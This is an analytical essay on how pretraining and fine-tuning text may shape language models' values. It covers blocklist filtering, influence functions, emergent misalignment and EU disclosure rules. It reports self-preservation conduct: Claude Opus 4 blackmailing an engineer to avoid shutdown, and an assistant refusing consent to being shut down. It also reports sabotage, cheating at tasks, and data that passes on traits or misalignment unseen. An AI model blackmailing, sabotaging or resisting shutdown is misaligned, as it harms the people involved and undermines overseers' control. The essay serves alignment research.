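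Catching 230 out of 230 documents does not show that the list has high recall, because the researchers fitted the list to these documents. They had also collected most of them by searching the corpus for science fiction terms, or had taken them from LessWrong (a forum with many posts on AI risk) and a collection of AI safety writing. A document found by searching for "Skynet" will always match a list that contains "Skynet". The rule of three would put recall at 98.7 percent or more, but it applies only if the documents are a random sample of all the relevant ones and nobody looked at them while writing the list.

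The test therefore measured recall mainly on texts that contained the words. The story about Marten and the steward has no robots, AIs or companies in it, so it would almost certainly have passed through the filter, and nobody knows how many such stories the corpus contains.

In a separate analysis, Tice and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to examine flagged documents, and they print three that it also marked for removal. One reports on a public meeting about the US Defense Department's use of AI, another is an essay on kinds of AI that developers should avoid, and the third is a podcast transcript. The researchers describe the transcript as an explicit reference to "genocidal conflict" between humans and AIs, but in the printed passage the speaker is imagining another human-like species. Their labelling rule covers any intelligent non-human, so the transcript may fit the rule without depicting AI.

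The paper does not give the share of flagged documents that GPT-5.1 confirmed. With that share and GPT-5.1's error rates, readers could have estimated the blocklist's precision. Without it, the identity from the first section allows a wide range of prevalences for the targeted content. If precision is 50 percent and recall is 90 percent, the prevalence is 9.30 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 5.2 percent. If precision is 2 percent and recall is the same, the prevalence is about 0.2 percent.

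A few days of reading would narrow this down a lot. Suppose coders read 400 flagged and 3,000 unflagged documents, chosen at random, and find an AI behaving badly in 40 of the flagged ones and none of the unflagged ones. If 9.30 percent of all documents were flagged, the prevalence would be between about 0.7 and 1.3 percent. At a minute per document, the reading would take about 57 hours. Tice and colleagues didn't need to know the prevalence, because their aim was to remove the text.

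### How a crude filter can support a good experiment

Tice and colleagues measured misalignment with 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI two courses of action. In one question, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the AI's goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook.

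Other language models then wrote nearly 15 million documents in which AIs face situations like those in the first group of questions. The AI behaves well in about half of them and badly in the rest. The researchers added one kind or the other to the unfiltered text, where it made up about 1 percent of the total. They had no documents written for the textbook questions, so they could use those questions to test whether any effect carried over to other material.

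The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. The flagged shares in the last two rows are estimates that assume nearly all the added documents would match the blocklist.

| Training text | Share of pretraining text flagged | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0% | 31% | 22% |
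| Unfiltered | 9.3% | 45% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with added documents about AIs behaving badly | about 10% | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with added documents about AIs behaving well | about 10% | 9% | 6% |

That assumption is reasonable because the good AIs in these documents are usually tempted first. Explaining why an AI did not deceive anyone or seize power takes much the same vocabulary as writing about a bad AI. The blocklist flagged similar shares of both kinds of document, yet training on the documents about bad AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices to 51 percent, while training on those about good AIs cut it to 9 percent. Someone predicting a model's behaviour from the flagged share of its training text would have expected these two models to behave alike.

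The filter still worked as an intervention, because the experiment required a contrast between two models, not a measurement of how often bad AIs appeared in the training text of either. Suppose that bad AIs appear in 2 percent of the text and the blocklist catches nine in ten of these passages. Its precision is then about 19 percent, and anyone who took 9.30 percent as the prevalence would overestimate it by a factor of nearly five. If bad AIs appear in only 0.2 percent of the text, that factor is ten times as large. In both cases, the filtered model is trained on about a tenth as much text about bad AIs as the unfiltered one. The filter also removed some harmless text, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents. On seven tests of general ability, the filtered model averaged 0.48 after post-training and the unfiltered one 0.49.

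Recall matters more than precision for this purpose. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 percent of the problematic text. If the blocklist missed half of that text, the models would differ less, and the experiment would probably underestimate the effect of removing all of it.

Low precision makes the result harder to interpret. The fall from 45 to 31 percent suggests that something in the flagged text made the model choose worse actions, but that text included neutral articles about AI and a lot of text unrelated to AI. The documents about bad AIs test Turner's hypothesis more directly. They raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook ones. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once,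 and their models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters.

Even a perfect count of a concept would leave out when the documents appear in training, which apparently also affects the model's behavior. In one variant of the experiment, the researchers added 500 million tokens about well-behaved AIs only at the very end of pretraining, about a tenth as much as in the main experiment. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on such documents throughout pretraining.

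### Counting what chatbots say about themselves

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) investigates where chatbots learned to produce sentences such as "As an AI language model, I do not possess consciousness", a target much better suited to lexical search. Šekrst used the infini-gram indexes of two pretraining corpora, the Pile (383 billion tokens, collected before chatbot transcripts were common) and Dolma (2.6 trillion tokens). Šekrst also searched two post-training sets for OLMo 2, an open model. One contains about 0.65 billion tokens of example conversations, and the other about 0.53 billion tokens of pairs of better and worse answers. The counts combine capitalised and lower-case forms, and both kinds of apostrophe.

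| Occurrences per billion tokens | The Pile | Dolma | Example conversations | Paired answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first phrase is almost 10,000 times as dense in the example conversations as in Dolma, and the Pile doesn't contain it. Šekrst estimated the size of the post-training sets from their number of characters, and Dolma only approximates the text that OLMo 2 learned from, but the resulting errors are negligible beside a factor of 10,000.

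Šekrst also gave the model the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. At the end of the main pretraining run, "feelings" had a probability of 0.13 percent and "access" had 96 percent, which is roughly what one would expect from how people write about things they don't have. After training on the example conversations, "feelings" rose to 25 percent. Together, the counts and the experiment are convincing evidence that the model learned this formula in post-training. Lexical search works here because the formula is a specific string of words.

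The counts are weaker evidence of whether developers wanted the phrase. In the paired answers, they include both the better and the worse answers, so they show that the phrase is common there but not that training favoured it.

Phrase counts are also a poor measure of how often text depicts machines when people use the same phrases about themselves. "I cannot feel" occurs 4,765 times in the Pile, compared with 95 for "I am an AI". Most uses of "I cannot feel" presumably come from people describing numb toes or similar complaints, and many uses of "I don't have feelings" are probably part of a longer phrase such as "I don't have feelings for him".

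Šekrst met the same problem when sorting the models' own answers with search patterns. One prompt quoted a sentence such as "I am conscious" and asked what had generated it. The patterns matched 72 apparent claims to consciousness or other inner life among the finished model's answers. Šekrst read them and found that all 72 only repeated the quoted sentence.

#### How often machines speak

Šekrst looked for depictions of talking machines by counting four phrases, each with and without a capital letter: "the chatbot said", "the chatbot replied", "asked the chatbot" and "the AI responded". Together they occur 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma. Dolma is almost seven times as large, so the rate rises only from 0.36 to 0.54 per billion tokens.

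That rise depends on the word "chatbot". The three phrases containing it go from 0.07 per billion in the Pile to 0.26 in Dolma, while "the AI responded" stays almost the same, at 0.29 and 0.28. A researcher who searched only for the "chatbot" phrases would conclude that talking machines are nearly four times as common in Dolma, but "chatbot" may just have become the usual word for what writers used to call a bot, a program or a computer.

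The phrases occur once in the two post-training sets combined. Šekrst rightly draws no conclusion from this. The sets contain about 1.2 billion tokens, so at Dolma's rate one would expect 0.6 occurrences.

Šekrst concludes that pretraining text depicts machines that speak, while in post-training text a machine is the speaker. A few genuine examples are enough to support the claim about pretraining text, and the hits surely include some. But they can't show how often machines speak in that text. If the 1,415 hits were a count of the concept, Dolma would contain one talking machine in every 1.8 billion tokens. That is hard to believe of a corpus that includes novels and Reddit posts. It is also hard to reconcile with the base model, which could already play a chatbot before any post-training when a prompt asked it to continue a story about one. Such prompts accounted for 74 percent of the 765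 times it described itself as an AI in the first person.

The model could have learned to do this from many androids, ship's computers and named robots, whose writers had no reason to use the phrase "the chatbot said". The speaker in "'Next year,' said the steward" is also a machine. Machines with minds are even harder to find, because a writer can show that a machine wants something without using a word like "want". For example, the steward asks every spring when it might see the sea. None of the phrases on Šekrst's list would lead a researcher to that sentence, or to any other description of what a machine thinks or feels.

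### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models worked for a fictional company and discovered that an engineer was about to shut them down. They also learned something compromising about the engineer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 percent of runs.

A year later, the company said that the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), says more cautiously that the model "most likely learned" what to expect of AIs from science fiction, where many AIs behave less well than Anthropic would like.

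Neither this account nor the shorter version for general readers, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports a count of such stories. The evidence is indirect. To test whether post-training had taught the model to blackmail, the researchers first ran a reduced version of post-training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. They concluded that the behaviour came from pretraining and that post-training had failed to remove it, probably because nearly all of the safety examples were ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model was acting on its own and using tools such as email.

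Kutasov and colleagues then found that, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and that, under another name, it relies less on the character it learned in post-training and more on depictions of AIs in its pretraining text.

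Finally, they tried to change those expectations by training a model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories were specifically about blackmail, but the model misbehaved less in the tests. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

Together, these results make a good case that pretraining was the source. The evidence that science fiction was responsible is much weaker. Pretraining text also contains many people who use a secret to save their jobs, and a model that treats the prompt as the start of a thriller could have learned what comes next from thrillers without any AI in them. The success of the stories does not identify the cause either, because a quite different remedy worked as well. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in three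 tests from 22 percent to about 1 percent using 3 million tokens of conversations in which an AI advises a person on an ethical dilemma. That result does not show that Claude misbehaved because it had read too little good advice.

A direct test would compare two models trained on the same text, except that one had read nothing about malevolent AIs. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained comes closest, but their blocklist removed far more than text about malevolent AIs, and they tested the model with multiple-choice questions.

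### Whether later training matters more

After AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs escape human control, some readers complained that such scenarios could bring about what they describe. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that depictions of AI in training text matter less than they seem to, because pretraining is "a minority influence" on how a model behaves.

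AI Futures Project's main example was Claude 4, then a current model, which mostly acts like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be rather than like the Terminator. Claude also seems to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people who write on the internet, and most fictional robots, care less about. The group expects post-training to matter even more in future, as developers use more computing power to train models on mathematics and programming problems. This could teach a model to pursue success by any means, regardless of how its training text depicted robots. The group admits that a larger share of the computing power need not mean a larger share of the influence on a model's values.

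It also discusses the clearest experiment for the opposing view, in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents that said Claude often cheats at its tasks. The model began to cheat more, but the effect largely disappeared after any later training that dealt with the model's behaviour.

The newer experiments only partly support this view. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on unfiltered text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model pretrained with added text about well-behaved AIs. So the effects of pretraining text can outlast some post-training. However, this post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, so it was weaker than the training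 that commercial models receive. One result also favours AI Futures Project. The model with added documents about bad AIs chose misaligned actions more often than the unfiltered model before post-training, but less often afterward.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. According to Kutasov and colleagues, post-training determines how a model behaves in situations like those it covers, and elsewhere the model reverts to what it learned in pretraining. If so, Claude 4 could be pleasant in almost every chat and still blackmail an engineer in an unfamiliar setting. Stories in the training text would rarely affect a model's behavior, but they might do so in the situations that worry people most.

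AI Futures Project also argues that one more scenario can hardly matter, because there are already thousands of stories about good AIs and thousands about bad ones. It gives no source for these figures. Its conclusion about a single scenario would hold for almost any total, but whether good and bad AIs are about equally common, as the figures suggest, could affect what a model predicts an AI will do.

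Reading even thousands of the documents the blocklist flagged would not show whether good or bad AIs are more common in the corpus. A story about a kind robot is flagged only if it contains a negative word or a term such as "Skynet", while a story about a murderous robot is likely to contain several. Bad AIs would therefore be over-represented among the flagged documents, much as critics of the accident were in the lawyers' search results. Coders would have to sample the unflagged documents as well.

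## Whether the contents that shape a model's values can be inventoried

Anyone who counts stories about malevolent AIs has already decided what to look for. The dispute over why Claude blackmailed a fictional engineer was partly about whether such stories were the right thing to look for, since thrillers without any AI in them could have taught the same lesson. A researcher tracing the origin of a model's values (what it tends to favour or refuse across many situations) might therefore prefer to start from a full list of the contents that could have shaped them.

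Inventorying the contents that shape a model's values is a very different task from estimating how often one named concept appears, which takes a written rule, a sample and enough readers. It also differs from listing every concept in the corpus, which has no natural end. The story about Marten and her steward is about a servant's revolt, but also about debt, grief, floods and a broken promise, and coders can divide each of these as finely as they like. They can finish only if they fix the headings beforehand, as librarians do.

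Reading a corpus isn't enough to list the contents that affect a model's values, because what belongs on the list depends on how the text affects a model. The list may be shorter than a list of all the concepts in the corpus, since most concepts presumably have no effect on a model's values. But it might also have to include text that a list of concepts would leave out, if text can change a model through something other than the ideas it expresses.

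### The argument against a complete inventory

An inventory by content sorts documents by what they express, so it requires a set of categories. Nobody knows beforehand which categories matter for a model's values. Reading more of the corpus might not reveal them, because a text can change a model's values without being about values. A careful reader could understand everything such a text expresses and still not know that it belongs in the inventory. If this is right, nobody can show that an inventory by content is complete.

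An inventory could still be complete by luck, or by including a category called "everything else", though that category would not help anyone find out what shaped the model. The argument depends mostly on the claim that text can shape a model's values without being about values, which researchers have tested.

### Flawed code and bad advice

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this did not happen after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

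In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the main comparison on four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
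| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two Qwen models also lost some points after training on secure code, so part of their decline came from fine-tuning itself and the rest came from the flaws in the insecure code.

Wang and colleagues got the same effect from bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

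These results strongly support the claim that nobody knows the relevant categories beforehand. Someone drawing up an inventory of text about values in 2024 would hardly have listed Python with security holes. The results are weaker evidence that text can matter without being about values, because an assistant that hands over dangerous code without a warning is behaving badly, and a reader who knows programming can see that. The educational control supports this reading, since insecure code did no such harm when the context made it legitimate. The persona implied by the answers may have changed the model, and people labeling the text could count that persona once somebody had thought of it.

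#### Differences that readers could not explain

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether all bad advice has the same effect. They trained Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They ranked the examples by predicted effect on misalignment, using influence functions (explained below), and separately by harmfulness, using the classifier WildGuard. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and trained the model again.

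| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The fifth that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Paulo and colleagues then had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to be more influential, but choosing examples by these ratings changed the model less than choosing them by influence. They say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

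The rankings also differed between models. For car advice, most pairs of models had rankings that correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Rankings from separate training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. An inventory of the text that influences one model might therefore be inaccurate for another.

Still, all 5,900 examples were bad advice, so most of the sorting by the obvious category had already happened. When half the examples were good advice, removing text by WildGuard's ratings changed the misalignment rate about as much as removing it by influence. Categories that a reader can recognise seem to explain the large differences here but leave many of the smaller ones unexplained.

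### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from training data in which a reader would recognise no sign of it, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything besides numbers and separators. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's.

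Nief and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 examples per dataset. In one version, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. Someone taking an inventory of the training documents could only classify them as something like "random numbers", the same category as lottery results.

The effect is fragile, though. The student had trained with an opening instruction that identified it as Qwen, and when tested without that instruction, it mentioned wolves only 12.9 percent of the time. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The preference also transferred weakly or not at all when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

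They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Many of the original experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so the conclusion may not apply to them. Costa and Vicente describe the service as training all the weights. If that is right, LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

A liking for wolves is a trivial value, but one clear case from the experiment is enough to refute the assumption that text must express a preference to pass it on. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

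### How far this applies to pretraining text

Like the studies of false claims, these experiments trained a finished model on examples that, unlike pretraining text, all pushed in the same direction. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code, at least on their test questions. Flawed code scattered among billions of ordinary web pages might therefore have very little effect.

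Human-written text also seems to have less effect than model-generated text. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, human-written text caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, worked backwards from misaligned models to web text. They looked for features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity, that became stronger after harmful fine-tuning. They kept the features that, when amplified, made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers. Then they searched a million web pages from Olmo 3's data, spread evenly over 24 topics, for the pages that most strongly activated 23 of these features.

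Many of the pages were about villains, manipulation or domination. Other features responded to a mocking or cynical tone on almost any subject. For some of these features, no topic made up more than a tenth of the top pages. An inventory organised by subject would have scattered those pages across all its headings.

Vetter and colleagues next fine-tuned models on 1,000 of the retrieved pages, lightly edited and turned into answers to invented questions. For Gemma 3, the version of this data that produced the most misalignment led to 4.6 percent misaligned answers and 32 percent incoherent ones. When the training data was new questions and answers that a language model wrote, inspired by the same pages, 10.4 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned and fewer than 10 percent were incoherent. New questions and answers inspired by random pages led to 4.0 percent misaligned answers.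 So the content of the pages mattered, but so did the format or the machine-written style.

None of this proves that the models learned those features from the pages. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the four models they studied had been trained on the pages, and they did not have the budget to add or remove such pages during pretraining.

Costa and Vicente describe a theory that would connect the two stages, in which a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and post-training selects one of them as the assistant. Training on flawed code then shifts the assistant towards a malicious character, because such code fits that character better than it fits a competent helper. If the theory is right, pretraining text determines which characters are available and which behaviour suggests each one. The link between sabotage and malice could be a pattern across many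 documents that no single document expresses.

Tice and colleagues changed models' choices through pretraining, but with documents about how AIs behave, which any inventory of text about values would include. Nobody has yet shown the same effect for pretraining text on an unrelated subject. The argument against a complete inventory is therefore strong for a model's training data as a whole, which includes fine-tuning data, but much less certain for pretraining text alone.

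### Ranking documents by their effect

If content is an unreliable guide, researchers could try to list documents by their effect on a model. The direct way to measure that effect is to remove one document, retrain the model and compare the results, but this is impractical for billions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining.

Let L(z) be the model's loss on document z, which measures how badly the model predicts it, and let f be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a certain reply. The estimated change in f from adding one more copy of z to the training text is

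−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

The symbol ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the model's parameters. Training on z pushes the parameters in the direction −∇L(z). H is the curvature of the total training loss, which measures how strongly the rest of the text counteracts a push in each direction. ∇f converts the resulting parameter change into a change in the reply.

For a model with a single parameter, suppose that ∇L(z) is −2, H is 4 and ∇f is 0.2. The influence is −0.2 × (1/4) × (−2) = 0.1. Since f is a logarithm, the extra copy multiplies the probability of the reply by e^0.1, an increase of about 11 percent. In a real model, H has a row and a column for each of billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate it.

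#### A reply about being shut down

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) first applied the method to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test case, a person asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refused, saying it enjoyed living and learning.

For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which the ship's computer Hal tells the crew that it enjoys working with them, during the countdown to their departure. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, facing a snake. In a separate search, limited to passages that shared vocabulary with the conversation, the top result was a quarrel between the body parts of a chronically ill person. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages were about Anglican bishops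 after the American Revolution and coalition politics in Israel. They shared little with the conversation except words such as "existing" and "continue".

A count of AI depictions would include the passage about Hal but miss the one about the man in the desert. If the ranking is right, stories about people who want to stay alive also helped enable a model to plead for its own survival. But Grosse and colleagues identified that theme after seeing the results, and it is easy to find a theme in a few passages.

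They also stress that each passage contributed very little. In the eight replies they plotted for the largest model, influences above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. For most experiments they searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each. Ten million such passages contain about 5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3. The models they analysed were smaller than the one that gave the reply and had not gone through post-training, so the ranking concerns how such a reply became possible and does not explain why the assistant gave that reply rather than another.

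#### How accurate the rankings are

Later tests of influence functions were often discouraging. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that they performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing training data or changing its weight.

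In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) built a test for pretraining whose right answer they largely knew. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain property from a corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the rest. They kept the test items that only the first model got right, since it had presumably learned those from the removed sentences. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each item had the property.

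Influence functions scored up to 86 percent for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 30 percent for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself". A standard keyword ranking scored 100 percent for reflexives, which makes sense because they depend on a handful of particular words. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, influence functions scored at most 35 percent. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things involved, such as Paris without France.

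Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". But these models were tiny by current standards and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text. Sindlinger and colleagues also chose properties they expected particular sentences to teach. Values probably depend more on the combined effect of many different texts, so they should be harder to trace.

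The problem persists in larger models. Ruis and colleagues (2025), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found that documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. But *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the gap between influential passages and those that state the fact narrows as models grow.

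The method works better on small fine-tuning sets. Paulo and colleagues sorted their bad-advice training examples into tenths by influence and trained a separate model on each tenth. Compared with a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about the same amount.

#### Why a perfect ranking would not be an inventory

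Even exact influence scores only measure a document's effect on a reply or behaviour that someone has chosen. A ranking of the documents that led a model to refuse to shut down may not show which ones made it dishonest or contemptuous of the poor. To find everything that shaped the model's values, researchers would first need a complete list of the behaviours in which those values appear. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures influence on a concept inside the model instead of on particular answers. This may give a cleaner ranking, but someone still has to choose the concept.

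Redundancy causes another difficulty. Suppose a thousand stories teach the same lesson and any hundred would be enough to teach it. Removing one story changes nothing, so each could get an influence score close to zero, even though removing all thousand would change the model.

A ranking also doesn't show why the top-ranked examples matter. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of data attribution methods is to provide that explanation, but Paulo and colleagues could not find one even though their ranking worked. Without an explanation, a developer can remove the top-ranked examples but can't say what to leave out of the next corpus.

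### Working without a complete list

Most decisions about training text don't require a complete inventory. A developer deciding whether to remove stories about treacherous AIs needs to know roughly how many there are, what else the filter would remove, and how a model trained without them would behave. The developer can estimate the first two by sampling and test the third with a controlled experiment. The impossibility of a complete inventory matters more to someone who wants to certify that nothing in the corpus will give a model bad values, since reading the corpus is unlikely to establish that.

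People can also discover categories they did not start with by reading random documents. By the rule of three, a sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one document from an unsuspected category that makes up 1 in 1,000. The chance falls to 3 percent for a category that makes up 1 in 100,000. In a corpus of a billion documents, that category would still contain 10,000 documents, more than the 6,000 examples that Betley and colleagues used for fine-tuning. They would be far more diluted than the fine-tuning examples, so they might do no harm. A reader also has to recognise the category when it turns up, and flawed code can pass for ordinary code. Searching by features, as Vetter and colleagues did, can help because it can group sarcastic pages on subjects that no reader would have thought to combine.

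A more radical reply is that researchers concerned with how a model behaves don't need to study the text at all, because they can test the model in thousands of situations. Such tests measure the combined effect of everything it has learned, including any influence that no reader could detect.

But testers choose which situations to test, and they can miss the ones that matter. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on mixtures of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned on the usual questions, whatever the share of insecure code. When the opening instruction concerned coding, it gave more misaligned answers the larger that share had been. A tester who knew the training data contained insecure code would have had a reason to try that instruction, so even a partial inventory can improve testing.

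Examining the model's internal features may help too. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before the models' answers showed any misalignment. This check also requires someone to have found the right feature first.

### What the European Union asks developers to disclose

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained them on. The rule took effect on 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

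| Subject | What the template asks for |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Kinds of text | A general description, such as fiction, scientific text or source code |
| Languages | A description of the languages covered |
| Public datasets | The names of the large ones, with links |
| Scraped websites | The top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies |
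| User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which services |
| Text generated by AI | The models that produced it |
| Illegal content | The steps taken to remove it |

These questions are about sources, and the template has no field for ideas, attitudes, norms or narratives. The closest field covers other relevant characteristics of the data, and its examples are regional and demographic. A developer could complete the template correctly without knowing whether its corpus mostly portrays AIs as kind or as murderous.

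That choice makes sense for the template's main purpose, which is to help copyright holders and others find out whether a developer used their material. The Commission also hopes that researchers will use the summaries to evaluate possible harms from the data, but the summaries will be less useful for that. The middle range for text size spans a factor of 10,000, and developers don't have to disclose each source's share of the mix. Even an exact breakdown by source would not give the prevalence of a concept. Johnson and colleagues found that narrative features varied almost as much within one source as across their whole dataset.

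A developer can list all of its sources from its own records, but not all of the ideas in them. Sources can also reveal something that the text does not. Nobody could tell from the student's training numbers that they came from a model told to love wolves. The template would at least require the developer to disclose which model generated them, but not what instructions that model had received.
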